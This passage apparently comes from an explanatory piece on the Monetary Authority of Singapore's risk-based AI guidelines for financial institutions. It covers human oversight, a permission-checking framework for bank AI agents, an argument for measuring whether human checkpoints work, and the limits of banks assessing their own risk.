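A legal requirement to review everything would waste money on safe cases, such as the claims that design C does not flag. MAS's guidelines for banks and other financial institutions tie the strength of the controls to the risk. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, the controls include testing, monitoring and human oversight, and institutions should review them regularly. The guidelines cover all forms of AI and take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028.

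According to The Straits Times, basic rules, such as not entering confidential information, are enough when staff use AI to proofread emails or summarise internal notes, but decisions on credit or insurance require closer scrutiny and stronger controls because they can seriously affect customers.

MAS has also worked with eight financial and payments companies on a framework for AI agents. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes the design, in which software checks each action against the applicable rules before the agent carries it out. The software then allows the action, allows it but flags it for later review, or pauses it. This lets a bank reserve human approval for actions it could not easily reverse. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful.

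Proportionate oversight still needs evidence that each check works. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He wants the industry to gather evidence on where intervention catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. MongoDB has an interest in wider use of AI agents, but such evidence could also justify more review where human checks catch many problems.

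The weakness of the Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) approach is that institutions largely assess their own risks. A bank that gives little weight to a customer's loss from a wrongly refused loan may rate its lending software as low-risk and assign it few reviewers. MAS guards against this by naming credit and insurance decisions as areas that need greater attention, but the bank still judges how much review is enough.
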